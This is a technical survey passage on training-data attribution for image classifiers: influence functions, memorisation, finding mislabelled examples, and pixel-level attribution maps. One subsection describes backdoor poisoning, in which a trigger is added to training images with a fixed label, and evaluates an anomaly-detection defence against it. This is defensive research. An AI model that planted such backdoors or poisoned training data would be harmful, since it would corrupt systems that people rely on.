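This calculation is closely related to training-data influence. Near a minimum, the parameters can move a long way in flat directions and only a little in steep ones without raising the training loss much. The inverse Hessian weights directions in the same way. Replacing each loss with its straight-line approximation therefore gives

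covariance ≈ ∇L(first)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(second)

up to a constant factor, which is the product in the classical influence score. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) makes the connection precise. If a training example gets more weight, the average loss on another input changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance of their losses. A positive covariance thus marks a helpful example. For models whose Hessian has an inverse, the classical influence function is the leading term of this Bayesian version, which doesn't require inverting the Hessian and so also works for neural networks.

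Adam and colleagues applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs that it had not trained on. The resulting map therefore indicates which photographs the network handles alike, but not which training photographs it learned from. Animals and objects form two large regions, with fruit and vegetables between them. Dogs, primates, birds and insects have their own areas within the animal region. This arrangement resembles WordNet, a database that sorts words into a hierarchy of categories and supplies ImageNet's labels. The arrangement was absent before training and emerged in stages, with the split between animals and objects appearing first, then finer groups such as dogs.

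To check the resemblance, Adam and colleagues took the 30 photographs most strongly correlated with each photograph, excluding those with the same label. These neighbours shared WordNet categories with the photograph more often than expected by chance, especially at intermediate levels of the hierarchy.

They excluded photographs with the same label because a shared label can create correlations on its own, as in the dysarthria matrix. At some settings, random changes to the last layer raise or lower the losses of all photographs with the same label together. Even in an untrained network, ten steps of random changes were enough to recover every label.

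In another test, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training photographs wrong labels. The losses on these photographs varied about twice as much as those on the others. Ranking photographs by this variation separated the two groups with a score of 0.958, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reason that fitting a wrong label requires very precise parameters, so small changes to them easily undo the fit.

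The map also depends on how far the parameters may move from their trained values. With a loose limit, photographs of similar colour group together, while with a tight limit the WordNet categories become visible. The results vary little among tight limits, which supports the main map, but the maps made with looser limits may describe something equally real about the network. Adam and colleagues stress that the kernel measures correlation, so it can suggest that two photographs depend on the same mechanism but can't identify that mechanism.

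### When one photograph matters

Leino and colleagues' class experts suggest that a few units encode a class's essential features. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that some correct predictions depend on a single unusual training image. Their experiment tested Feldman's theory about long-tailed data, in which many rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share. If only one training image shows a particular kind of sheep, a network can learn to recognise that kind only by memorising the image's label.

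Feldman and Zhang measured influence by retraining. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, so each training image was included for about 1,400 networks and left out for about 600. If 75% of the networks trained with an image and 50% of those trained without it label a test image correctly, the training image's influence on that test image is 0.25. The same networks can be used to estimate influence for every pair of images, whereas leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs even with only 50,000 images. An image's memorisation score is its influence on the prediction for that same image.

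They then counted pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They also trained 4,000 networks each for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and for MNIST:

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
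| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

To confirm the effect, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained the network 100 times. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. This drop accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points the network lost on the whole test set, so the removed images had almost no effect on the other predictions.

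Some of the pairs are artefacts of data collection. Influences above 0.4 nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in different photographs. The count also depends somewhat on chance. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 selection with new networks, about 82% of the pairs appeared both times.

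These results show that a class average can miss how the network recognises rare examples. If a rare kind of sheep makes up 1% of its class, it contributes only about 1% of the weight in the average, even if the network recognises it in an entirely different way. The results don't refute the idea of an essence, since rare photographs might act through the same units as common ones, and about 97% of ImageNet's test images didn't depend on a single training image in this way.

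Feldman and Zhang also tried to save computation by training the whole network once on all the CIFAR-100 images and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. They found 38 training images with memorisation scores above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation had evidently happened in the earlier layers, which had learned to represent unusual images much like the others in their class. Influence scores that use only the last layer may miss the effects of this memorisation.

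Memorised images include both mislabelled ones and rare but useful ones, and Feldman's theory implies that a network can't always distinguish the two. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size, so discarding every memorised image as an error would make the network less accurate.

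Later work has mostly supported this account. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites similar results by Zheng and Jiang on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

Feldman and Zhang predicted that limiting memorisation would harm under-represented groups most. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested much the same idea on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. When the researchers suppressed memorisation during training, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Classes with more images sometimes improved.

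## Which training examples are responsible for a misclassification

If one unusual training image can make a prediction correct, another can make one wrong. For the sheep that the network labels "dog", we might call a training photograph responsible if removing it would correct the answer, lower the loss on the true label, or lower the probability of the wrong one. These are different requirements. Suppose the network gives the sheep the probabilities in the first row below, and that we retrain it without photographs A, B and C in turn:

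| Photograph removed | Sheep | Dog | Other | Loss on "sheep" | Dog score minus sheep score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 1.25 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.02 | −0.06 |

Removing A lowers the loss most and removing B lowers the probability of "dog" most, but only removing C corrects the answer. Without B, the network predicts "other", which is also wrong.

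The last column, the loss on "sheep" minus the loss on "dog", comes closest to what we want from a correction, since it is negative whenever the model rates "sheep" as more likely than "dog". *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) uses the same contrast to trace errors in generated text. Its method scores a training example by its influence towards the wrong output minus its influence towards the right one. In generated text, making a wrong sentence less likely need not make the right one more likely, because the probability can go to countless other sentences.

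With only two classes, the contrast makes no difference, because when one probability falls, the other rises. Ladhak and colleagues think it is also unnecessary with a few classes, but B shows it can matter with three. On news summaries, removing the training examples their method flagged cut invented names by 70%, compared with 20% for the best rival method. Their method had two other new components, so the contrast may explain only part of the improvement.

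*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) measures how training examples influence the loss for whichever label the model chose. The paper tests these influence scores on a BERT model that rates the sentiment of reviews. Retraining without the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% after random removal.

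### Removing enough to change the answer

Many errors don't depend on a single example, so we may have to look for a set. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, search for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a classifier's answer. They estimate how much removing each example would change the predicted probability, then select examples in order, largest change first, until the combined change would move the probability across the decision threshold. They then recalculate the influences as if those examples were gone, and look for a smaller set within the first.

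In one case, removing a single training example was enough to change the prediction. The classifier had rated a film review as negative, although the review praised the film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". The training example was a negative review that called another film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews share some words but express opposite opinions, which gives a person a reason to dispute the prediction.

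The sets were usually much larger. With word counts as features, the method found a set for 78% of the film reviews, with an average of 151 training examples per set, and retraining without the set changed the prediction in nearly all of these cases. For graded student essays, the method found a set only 12% of the time. All the classifiers were logistic regressions. Several different sets may each be enough to change the same prediction, so an example that belongs to one of them is responsible for the prediction only in a weak sense.

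Correct predictions can be just as easy to reverse. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) reports that, in two-class models with a convex loss, relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples was always enough to reverse a prediction. Koh and Liang instead changed the pixels of training images, too slightly for a person to notice, and retrained only the last layer of a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They tried to reverse each of 591 correct predictions. Changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough for 335 of them, and changing ten was enough for all but one.

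So an example isn't necessarily faulty just because changing it would correct an error. The same applies to a repair method in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), which takes the training examples that most support the wrong prediction, gives them the misclassified input's correct label, and trains the model for a few more steps. For our sheep, this could mean relabelling good photographs of dogs as sheep. The paper therefore also checks how many other predictions change.

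### Why harmful examples carry the wrong label

Bacha and George observe that the most harmful training examples for a misclassified image often have the label the network wrongly chose. The arithmetic of the network's last layer explains much of this.

Let φ be the list of features that enter the last layer for a training photograph. The score of class k is wₖ · φ, where wₖ is that class's list of weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to this score is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the photograph's label and 0 for every other class. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to wₖ is (pₖ − yₖ)φ. Marking the same quantities for the test photograph with a prime, we can multiply the two gradients and add up the classes:

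gradient similarity = (p − y) · (p′ − y′) × (φ · φ′)

The dysarthria scores were sums of products like this one. The first factor depends only on labels and probabilities, and it determines the product's sign whenever the features are similar enough that φ · φ′ is positive.

For the misclassified sheep, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, p′ − y′ is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). A training photograph of a dog with the same probabilities has a p − y of (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), so the first factor is −0.16 − 0.21 + 0.01 = −0.36, and the dog is harmful. A training sheep with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a p − y of (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), so the first factor is +0.54.

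The next table adds three photographs and two quantities. If the features are similar, a positive number means that training on the photograph helps by lowering the quantity in that column.

| Label of training photograph | Probabilities (sheep, dog, other) | Loss on "sheep" | Dog score | Dog score minus sheep score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | .2, .7, .1 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Dog | .7, .2, .1 | −1.11 | −0.80 | −1.50 |
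| Sheep | .6, .3, .1 | +0.54 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| Other | .2, .7, .1 | +0.24 | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| Dog | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here too, the ranking of training examples depends on the quantity chosen. The training sheep lowers the loss on "sheep" the most, but the photograph labelled "other" lowers the dog score the most, because the network also mistakes that photograph for a dog.

The signs for dogs and sheep in the "Loss on 'sheep'" column don't depend on the invented probabilities. Write r for p′ − y′ and c for the training photograph's label. The first factor is the sum over all classes of pₖ × (rₖ − r꜀). The wrongly chosen class, dog, always has the largest value in r, here 0.7, so every term is zero or negative for a training dog. The true class has the smallest value, so every term is zero or positive for a training sheep. In many networks the features can't be negative, so φ · φ′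 can't be either. By this measure, a training dog can never help the misclassified sheep and a training sheep can never harm it, whatever such a network has learned.

Curvature can break the rule, as it did for the correctly labelled 7s that harmed another 7, and so can gradients from earlier layers. Still, dogs are usually expected at the top of the harmful list, so the list is informative because it shows which dogs they are. For Bacha and George's sheep, the two most harmful images were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a photograph of a dog with a sheep, in which the dog's region mattered most.

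*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) gives a similar example from unaltered MNIST data, in which the network classified a handwritten 4 as a 2. Six of the ten most influential training images were harmful, and all six were 2s that looked like the test image. In Zhu and Cangelosi's food photographs, the harmful examples for a samosa included gyoza and apple pie. Such lists show which members of another class the network has trouble distinguishing from the test image.

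The last row of the table is more surprising, because a dog that the network fits well has almost no influence. With probabilities of .01, .98 and .01, its factor is only −0.021, and a dog fitted perfectly has no influence at all. The network may have learned what a dog looks like from thousands of ordinary dogs, yet each gets almost no blame for the misclassified sheep. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) illustrates the problem with a curve fitted through points. Removing a point that lies exactly on the curve changes nothing, even for a test point right beside it. This is correct for the removal of one point, because its neighbours still hold the curve in place.

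Yang, Gu and Sun change the comparison to give such points credit. They first adjust the network to do worse on the test image and use its predictions as substitute labels for the training data. They then gradually restore the real labels and add up each example's influence along the way, much as integrated gradients adds up derivatives between a baseline and an image. To find the examples that oppose the correct label, they start from a network adjusted to do better on the test image. For a 4 that resembled a 9, the top eight opposing examples were all 9s that resembled 4s.

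### The same outliers for every error

Examples that the network fits badly have the opposite problem of turning up as explanations for too many predictions. Removing an outlier can shift the parameters a long way, which affects many test inputs even if the shift isn't specific to any of them. Suppose removing an outlier shifts two parameters by (10, 10), while removing an ordinary example shifts them by (0, 2). For a test input whose loss depends only on the second parameter, with a gradient of (0, 1), the effects are 10 and 2. The outlier ranks first, as it would for an input whose loss depends only on the first parameter.

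Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, ask a modified question. If we may change the model only by a fixed small amount, which training example should we reweight to have the largest effect on this prediction? With a limit on how far the parameters move, the answer is the example with the largest value of

influence on the test loss ÷ length of H⁻¹∇L(train)

In the example above, this divides the outlier's 10 by 14.1 and the ordinary example's 2 by 2, giving scores of 0.71 and 1, so the ordinary example now ranks higher. A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss across the data, and divides by the square root of the training example's influence on itself. Both versions effectively compare the directions of two changes and ignore their sizes.

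In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary influence selected only 2,279 different training images as the most helpful for 10,000 test images. The network gave these images' own labels an average probability of 0.43, so many of them were hard or unusual cases. The second version of RelatIF selected 8,336 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. When the network misclassified a red truck as a car, RelatIF showed that the main support for the wrong label came from red cars of a similar shade and shape.

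Barshan and colleagues also retrained a logistic regression on handwritten digits without the training example that ordinary influence or RelatIF ranked first. Removing ordinary influence's top example changed the test loss by 0.0106 on average, and removing RelatIF's changed it by 0.0086. The change in loss across the training set was about 13 times smaller with RelatIF, so its examples were more specific to the prediction being explained.

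The objection to RelatIF is that it no longer identifies the training examples most responsible for the error. If a mislabelled outlier caused the error, removing it is the right repair, but RelatIF may rank it lower because it also caused other errors. Examples that look like the test image are more convincing to a person, but the resemblance doesn't show that they had the largest effect. Barshan and colleagues accept that the best choice depends on the purpose, and suggest that someone cleaning a dataset may want both lists. I think the ordinary influence score is the better starting point for finding the cause of an error, and RelatIF is better for showing what the network confused the image with.

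Bacha and George had the same trouble with outliers, so they used the cosine between gradients. The dogs with probabilities of .98 and .7 have factors of −0.021 and −0.36, but cosines of −0.80 and −0.90. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* also avoids rewarding noisy labels, but it does so by scoring a set of examples on how much more uncertain the model would become about the test input without them.

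### Finding mislabelled examples

The tendency of influence functions to pick out outliers is useful for finding wrong labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that a debugging method should be judged by whether it finds faults such as mislabelled data, because matching the results of retraining is only a step towards that goal.

Self-influence is the influence of a training example on its own loss. If a network trained on the other photographs of sheep and dogs would classify an image as a sheep, it can fit the label "dog" only by training on that image. Removing the image would then sharply raise the loss on it. In logistic regression, self-influence depends on the square of the probability given to labels other than the recorded one, so the 99-fold gap in that probability between a mislabelled photograph and a well-fitted one becomes a gap of about 9,800-fold.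 Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score measures much the same thing by retraining.

In 2017, Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 emails, again with a logistic regression, after flipping 10% of the "spam" and "not spam" labels. They simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects any wrong label. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first repaired the data sooner than checking in random order or starting with the highest loss.

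Recent results on images are more mixed. Zhu and Cangelosi looked at the 20 images with the highest self-influence in the original MNIST data and judged 16 of them mislabelled or ambiguous. But an ambiguous digit isn't necessarily an error, and it may be the only example of an unusual way of writing that digit. When Yang, Gu and Sun flipped 10% of the labels in small training sets, four methods separated wrong labels from correct ones with scores of 0.85 to 0.89 on MNIST, where 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-10, the three methods that could run scored only 0.68 to 0.74.

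Results also depend on how researchers estimate and adjust the scores. When 20% of MNIST labels were wrong, *f-INE* (2025), which allows for randomness in training, found on average 3.83% more of the wrong labels than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK, but hardly more than TracIn. Li and colleagues divide each self-influence score by the sum of the top-ranked scores before comparing examples. The best number of scores to add up was 10 for one type of network and 100 for another. They could find these numbers because they knew which labels they had changed, but someone cleaning a real dataset doesn't know which labels are wrong.

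In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) found that self-influence was the best of four signals for detecting labels changed at random. It worked less well when there were few errors, and much less well when all the errors were in one class. A likely reason is that the network can learn a consistent error from any of the examples that share it. If annotators label many lynxes as tabbies, removing one has little effect because the network still learns the same rule from the others.

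Self-influence also failed to find images that didn't belong in the data at all. Myrtakis and colleagues added pictures from one class of another dataset, such as clothing among handwritten digits, and gave them all the same existing label. The network learned to assign that label to the added pictures with perfect accuracy, so their self-influence didn't stand out.

When labelling errors are confined to one class, the network's mistakes on new images may be a better guide to them. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s, then averaged each training image's influence over all the misclassified test images. A threshold on this average flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. By my calculation from the size of the dataset, about 96% of the flagged images had wrong labels. For one misclassified 9, the ten most harmful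 training images were all relabelled 9s.

The last-layer arithmetic explains why this works so well. A relabelled 9 has the label that the network wrongly predicted, it looks like the test image, and the network fits it badly. It corresponds to the second dog in the table, which the network classified as a sheep and whose factor was three times the first dog's.

The same method worked less well on chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training examples had changed labels. They consider this more than chance would produce, but if 20% of all labels were wrong, ten random examples would include three or more wrong ones about 32% of the time. Their averages over all the misclassified X-rays are better evidence. Examples with changed labels had higher scores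 on average, but their scores overlapped with those of the other examples much more than for the digits. Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that using only the last layer's curvature made the scores less reliable.

### When the fault is missing data

A model can also make errors when every label is correct. Koh and Liang created such a case with the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals. A logistic regression used 127 features to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

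Inspecting the model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang therefore picked a misclassified child at random and calculated the influence of every training patient. The four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patients on the list. The three who had returned to hospital had a harmful influence, and the fourth had a helpful one. They then calculated how changing each feature of these four patients would affect the test loss, and the "child" feature made a large contribution.

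This is an impressive diagnosis, but the conditions were favourable. Logistic regression has a single best set of parameters, so the influence estimates were well founded. "Child" was a named input with its own weight, and only four training patients had it, so the rest of the data did little to constrain that weight. A network that classifies photographs has no input for "lamb" or "muddy sheep". It may represent such a property across many units that also serve other purposes, and hundreds of training photographs may contribute to a misclassification. Koh and Liang also knew what they had removed, so they could recognise the right answer.

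The four children explain the error, but none of their records was wrong. Removing the three harmful ones might well correct many predictions, but the only child left would be one who had not returned to hospital, so the data would suggest that no child ever does. The proper fix is to restore the 20 missing children, which lowers the share who returned from 75% to 12.5%. Influence scores could not identify those children, because the scores cover only examples in the training set.

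Sometimes the training set contains nothing relevant. Bacha and George mention a network that has seen cows mostly on grass and calls a cow in a desert a camel. The last-layer formula will still rank the camels as harmful, since they carry the label the network wrongly chose, and an engineer could waste a lot of time looking for something wrong with them. If the harmful list were full of typical, correctly labelled camels and the helpful list contained no cow in a similar setting, that would suggest missing data. The engineer could check this by adding some photographs of cows in deserts and retraining, then comparing the result with the effect of removing the most harmful camels.

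## Which features are responsible for a misclassification

Networks that classify photographs have no named inputs like the "child" feature in the hospital data, so researchers look for the responsible feature in the network's internal units or in regions of the training photographs.

### Comparing one image with its class

In the February 2018 version of their paper, Leino and colleagues used internal influence to examine individual predictions of their retinopathy network. They ranked the units by average influence on a class, then compared this ranking with the units' influences for one photograph. The two should roughly agree if the prediction for that photograph depends on the same units as predictions for the rest of the class.

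Leino and colleagues show two photographs of eyes with the most severe disease, class 5. The network classified one correctly, and the influences for that photograph followed the class-5 order. It put the other in class 1, no disease, but the influences for that photograph did not follow the class-1 order. The researchers say the network made the correct prediction for the correct reason and the error for an incorrect one. The comparison requires only the network's prediction, so if it were reliable, a clinic could use it to catch severe cases that the network classifies as healthy.

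Leino and colleagues give no statistic, but a rank correlation would provide one. It is 1 if two lists put the units in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five units have these influences on the score for class 1:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Rank correlation with the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class average | 5 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 | |
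| Photograph A | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Photograph B | −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.3 |

For photograph B, the units rank 4th, 1st, 3rd, 2nd and 5th, so they differ from their ranks in the class by 3, 1, 0, 2 and 0 places. The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 14 / (5 × 24) = 0.3.

With five units, about a third of random orders would score at least 0.3. With 4,096 units, only about 5% would fall outside ±0.03, so 0.3 would be clear evidence of some agreement with the class. But to call 0.3 suspiciously low, we need to know how often photographs that the network correctly puts in class 1 score that low, not how often random orders do.

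Rare photographs may well score low, since Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that networks may recognise them in other ways. Suppose a network puts 10,000 photographs in class 1, and 9,500 of them belong there. If 4% of the correct predictions and 40% of the errors score below 0.3, errors are ten times as likely to score low, but the low scores include 380 correct predictions and only 200 errors.

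A low correlation can also appear when the network uses its units in the same way for both photographs. Suppose each class score is a weighted sum of the units. Each unit's influence on the score for class 1 is then its weight, which is the same for every photograph, so even misclassified photographs have a correlation of 1. But Leino and colleagues use probabilities, and a unit's influence on the probability of class 1 also depends on which other classes have high probabilities. If a typical photograph gets 0.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2, the influences are proportional to the weights for class 1 minus those for class 2. If a misclassified photograph gets 0.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 5, they are proportional to the weights for class 1 minus those for class 5.

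Suppose three units have weights (3, 2, 1) for class 1, (0, 1, 2) for class 2 and (3, 0, −2) for class 5. Class 1 minus class 2 gives (3, 1, −1) for the typical photograph, and class 1 minus class 5 gives (0, 2, 3) for the error. These differences rank the units in opposite orders, so the rank correlation is −1, but it reflects only which class came second. Using class scores instead of probabilities would remove this effect but make the measure useless in a layer this simple.

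The two photographs therefore illustrate an idea without testing it. The November version omits the passage and mentions debugging tools only as future work.

### A score for unusual predictions

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) scores how normal each prediction is by comparing it with trusted examples that the network is known to process normally. As with the loss kernel, the method makes many small changes to the parameters and records how the loss on each image varies. It measures the loss on a test image against the network's own answer, since the image's true label is unknown. For each class, it averages the correlations between this loss and the losses on the trusted examples of that class. The score is the highest of these averages.

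For example, a test image might have average correlations of 0.2 with the trusted sheep, 0.6 with the dogs and 0.1 with the cars. Its score is 0.6. An image with averages of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 scores only 0.2, which suggests that the network's answer depends on something it doesn't use for any of the trusted classes.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on networks with backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a faint pattern, to some of the training images and giving them all the same label. The network learns to give that label to any image with the trigger. The researchers knew in advance that the trigger caused the misclassifications, so they could check whether they could identify it using the score.

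They rated each defence on how far it reduced the attack's success without reducing accuracy on normal images, where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. For seven kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images altered, their defence averaged 0.963, compared with 0.931 for the best rival. Across four datasets, the averages were 0.910 and 0.833. However, they set the cut-off between normal and abnormal scores at the value that gave the best rating, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger.

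This is the kind of quantitative test that the retinopathy comparison lacked, but it does not identify the responsible units and may not work for ordinary mistakes. Keenan and colleagues argue that it succeeds because a backdoor must not disturb the network's normal predictions, so it has to depend on parameter changes that hardly affect normal images. Ordinary errors need not depend on such changes. If a sheep's face and fur activate the same units as a real dog's, the loss for the answer "dog" will rise and fall with the losses on the trusted dogs, and the sheep will get a high score even though the network misclassified it.

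The score also did less well on unusual images that had not been tampered with. Keenan and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network images that belonged to none of its classes but resembled its training data. The better of two versions of their method scored 86.5 at separating these from normal images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A simpler method that compares each image's internal representation with its nearest neighbours scored 90.6.

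To test whether the method can detect ordinary errors, one could compare the scores of real dogs and other animals among all the photographs that a network classifies as dogs. Keeping the predicted label the same matters because a shared label alone can make losses rise and fall together.

### From a training image to its pixels

The influence of a training photograph can also be divided among its pixels. Koh and Liang derived a formula for this in 2017. They replace a training image x with a slightly altered copy, x + δ, and ask how the loss on a test image would change. The trained parameters move by roughly −(1/n)H⁻¹ times the difference between the gradients of the two versions. For a small δ, that difference is ∇ₓ∇L(train) × δ, where ∇ₓ∇L(train) is a table of how fast each parameter's gradient changes with each pixel. This gives

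change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(train) δ

The product of everything before δ is a list with one number per pixel. If a pixel's number is positive, raising that pixel's value and retraining would raise the test loss.

Koh and Liang point out that the formula can help identify the features of a training example that are most responsible for a prediction, and they used it to do so in the hospital case. Bacha and George credit them with the idea but write that its potential for explanation went unrecognised, which is unfair to the earlier work. Their paper adds a version for explaining image classifiers and tests of the resulting maps.

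Their version, training feature attribution, starts from the cosine between gradients instead. If g is the gradient of the loss on the training image, g′ the gradient of the loss on the test image, and |g| and |g′| their lengths, the cosine is

S = (g · g′) / (|g| × |g′|)

Bacha and George then differentiate S with respect to the pixels x of the training image. If the image changes by δ, S changes by about δ · ∇ₓS, so ∇ₓS is a map of how sensitive the similarity is to each pixel. Computing it requires differentiating the network twice, once with respect to its parameters and once with respect to the pixels. The raw maps are noisy, so Bacha and George add random noise to 50 copies of the training image and average the resulting maps.

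An example using ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising large weights, motivates the method. The rule to learn is y = x₁ + x₂. Every training example has x₂ = 0 except one, (0, c), so the model can learn the effect of x₂ only from that example. For a test input (0, t), the prediction is tc²/(c² + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With c = 2, t = 3 and λ = 1, it is 2.4. The model is simple enough that each training example's contribution to the prediction can be calculated exactly, and the whole 2.4 comes from the second feature of (0, 2).

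Dividing the contribution between features adds little in this case because the example's first feature is zero. It is more informative if we replace (0, 2) with (1, 2), labelled 3, and let the other training examples be (1, 0) and (2, 0), labelled 1 and 2. The prediction for (0, 3) is now 2.52. The example (1, 2) contributes 3.48, with +4.06 from its second feature and −0.58 from its first, and the other two examples together contribute −0.97. One feature of an example can therefore raise a prediction while another lowers it.

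These figures are contributions, however, whereas the maps for photographs show sensitivities. The difference is the same as between conductance and internal influence, and it can be drastic here. In the original example, the gradients for (0, c) and (0, t) point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. This is the maximum for a cosine, so all its derivatives are zero, and the map would assign zero to the one feature that accounts for the entire prediction. Averaging over noisy copies makes the maps look cleaner and also fixes this problem, because noise in x₁ turns the gradient away from the test gradient and a larger x₂ turns it back.

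### The sheep and the red square

Bacha and George made their maps with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs in which several objects often appear together. The maps depend on the test image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlights the person when the test image is labelled "person" and the dog when it is labelled "dog".

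The map helps explain why the network called a sheep a dog. A list of photographs is enough to explain how the dalmatian contributed to the error, but the photograph of a dog with a sheep could have contributed in two ways. The network might have learned what dogs look like from the dog, or it might have connected the sheep's appearance with the label "dog". The map highlights the dog, which favours the first, simpler explanation. Since this is only one map, one could test the explanation by covering the dog, retraining the network, and checking whether the loss on the misclassified sheep falls further than after covering an equal area elsewhere in the photograph.

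Bacha and George also created an error with a known cause by adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep, then training a network to tell sheep from cows. The test photographs had no square, and the network often misclassified sheep as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep itself. The most influential training photographs were of sheep with the red square, and their Grad-CAM maps highlighted the square. Without the maps, these photographs would have shown little, since any set of training sheep from this dataset would contain red squares.

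Grad-CAM could not have highlighted the square, because the square was missing from the test photograph. Internal influence, however, can reveal a feature whose absence caused an error. Suppose the sheep score is 4a + b, where unit a detects the red square and unit b detects wool, and the cow score is always 2. A sheep without the square has a = 0 and b = 1, so its sheep score is 1 and the network classifies it as a cow. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, so unit a would add nothing to its explanation. But the unit's internal influence on the sheep score is still 4, the largest of any unit, and an engineer who looked up what activates it would find the red square. The dispute over conductance tends to obscure this advantage of measuring sensitivity.

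In a larger experiment, Bacha and George added a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a three-class subset of CIFAR-10. They then put the same square on test images of ships. When more of the dog images had the square, the network called these ships dogs more often, and a larger share of the highest-scoring training pixels fell inside the square.

This agreement is encouraging, but a bright square with sharp edges might stand out in such maps even if the network didn't use it. A good control would put the square on the same proportion of images in all three classes, so that it doesn't help predict the label. If the maps still highlighted the square, they would be detecting conspicuous features rather than shortcuts.

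### Masking the training pixels

Bacha and George's main quantitative test asks whether the highlighted pixels have more effect on learning than others. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 most helpful images from the remaining 10%, which made 1,000 pairs. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each chosen image, replaced the rest with the average colour of the dataset, and trained the network on the result for a single step. They then repeated this with randomly chosen pixels. The table gives the average change in test loss, so a more negative number means that the step helped more:

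| Pixels kept | Highest-scoring pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 30% | −0.042 | +0.074 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels did better than random ones at every level below 100%, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. The intervals may be too narrow, though, because they treat the 1,000 pairs as independent even though each test image appears in 20 of them.

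In these rows, keeping the best 10% of the pixels helped more than keeping the best 70%, and a random 10% helped about as much as a random 70%. If the method only separated useful pixels from useless ones, keeping more of the best pixels should not make the step less helpful. An image with 90% of its pixels replaced looks very unlike a photograph, so some of these changes probably come from training on such an odd image.

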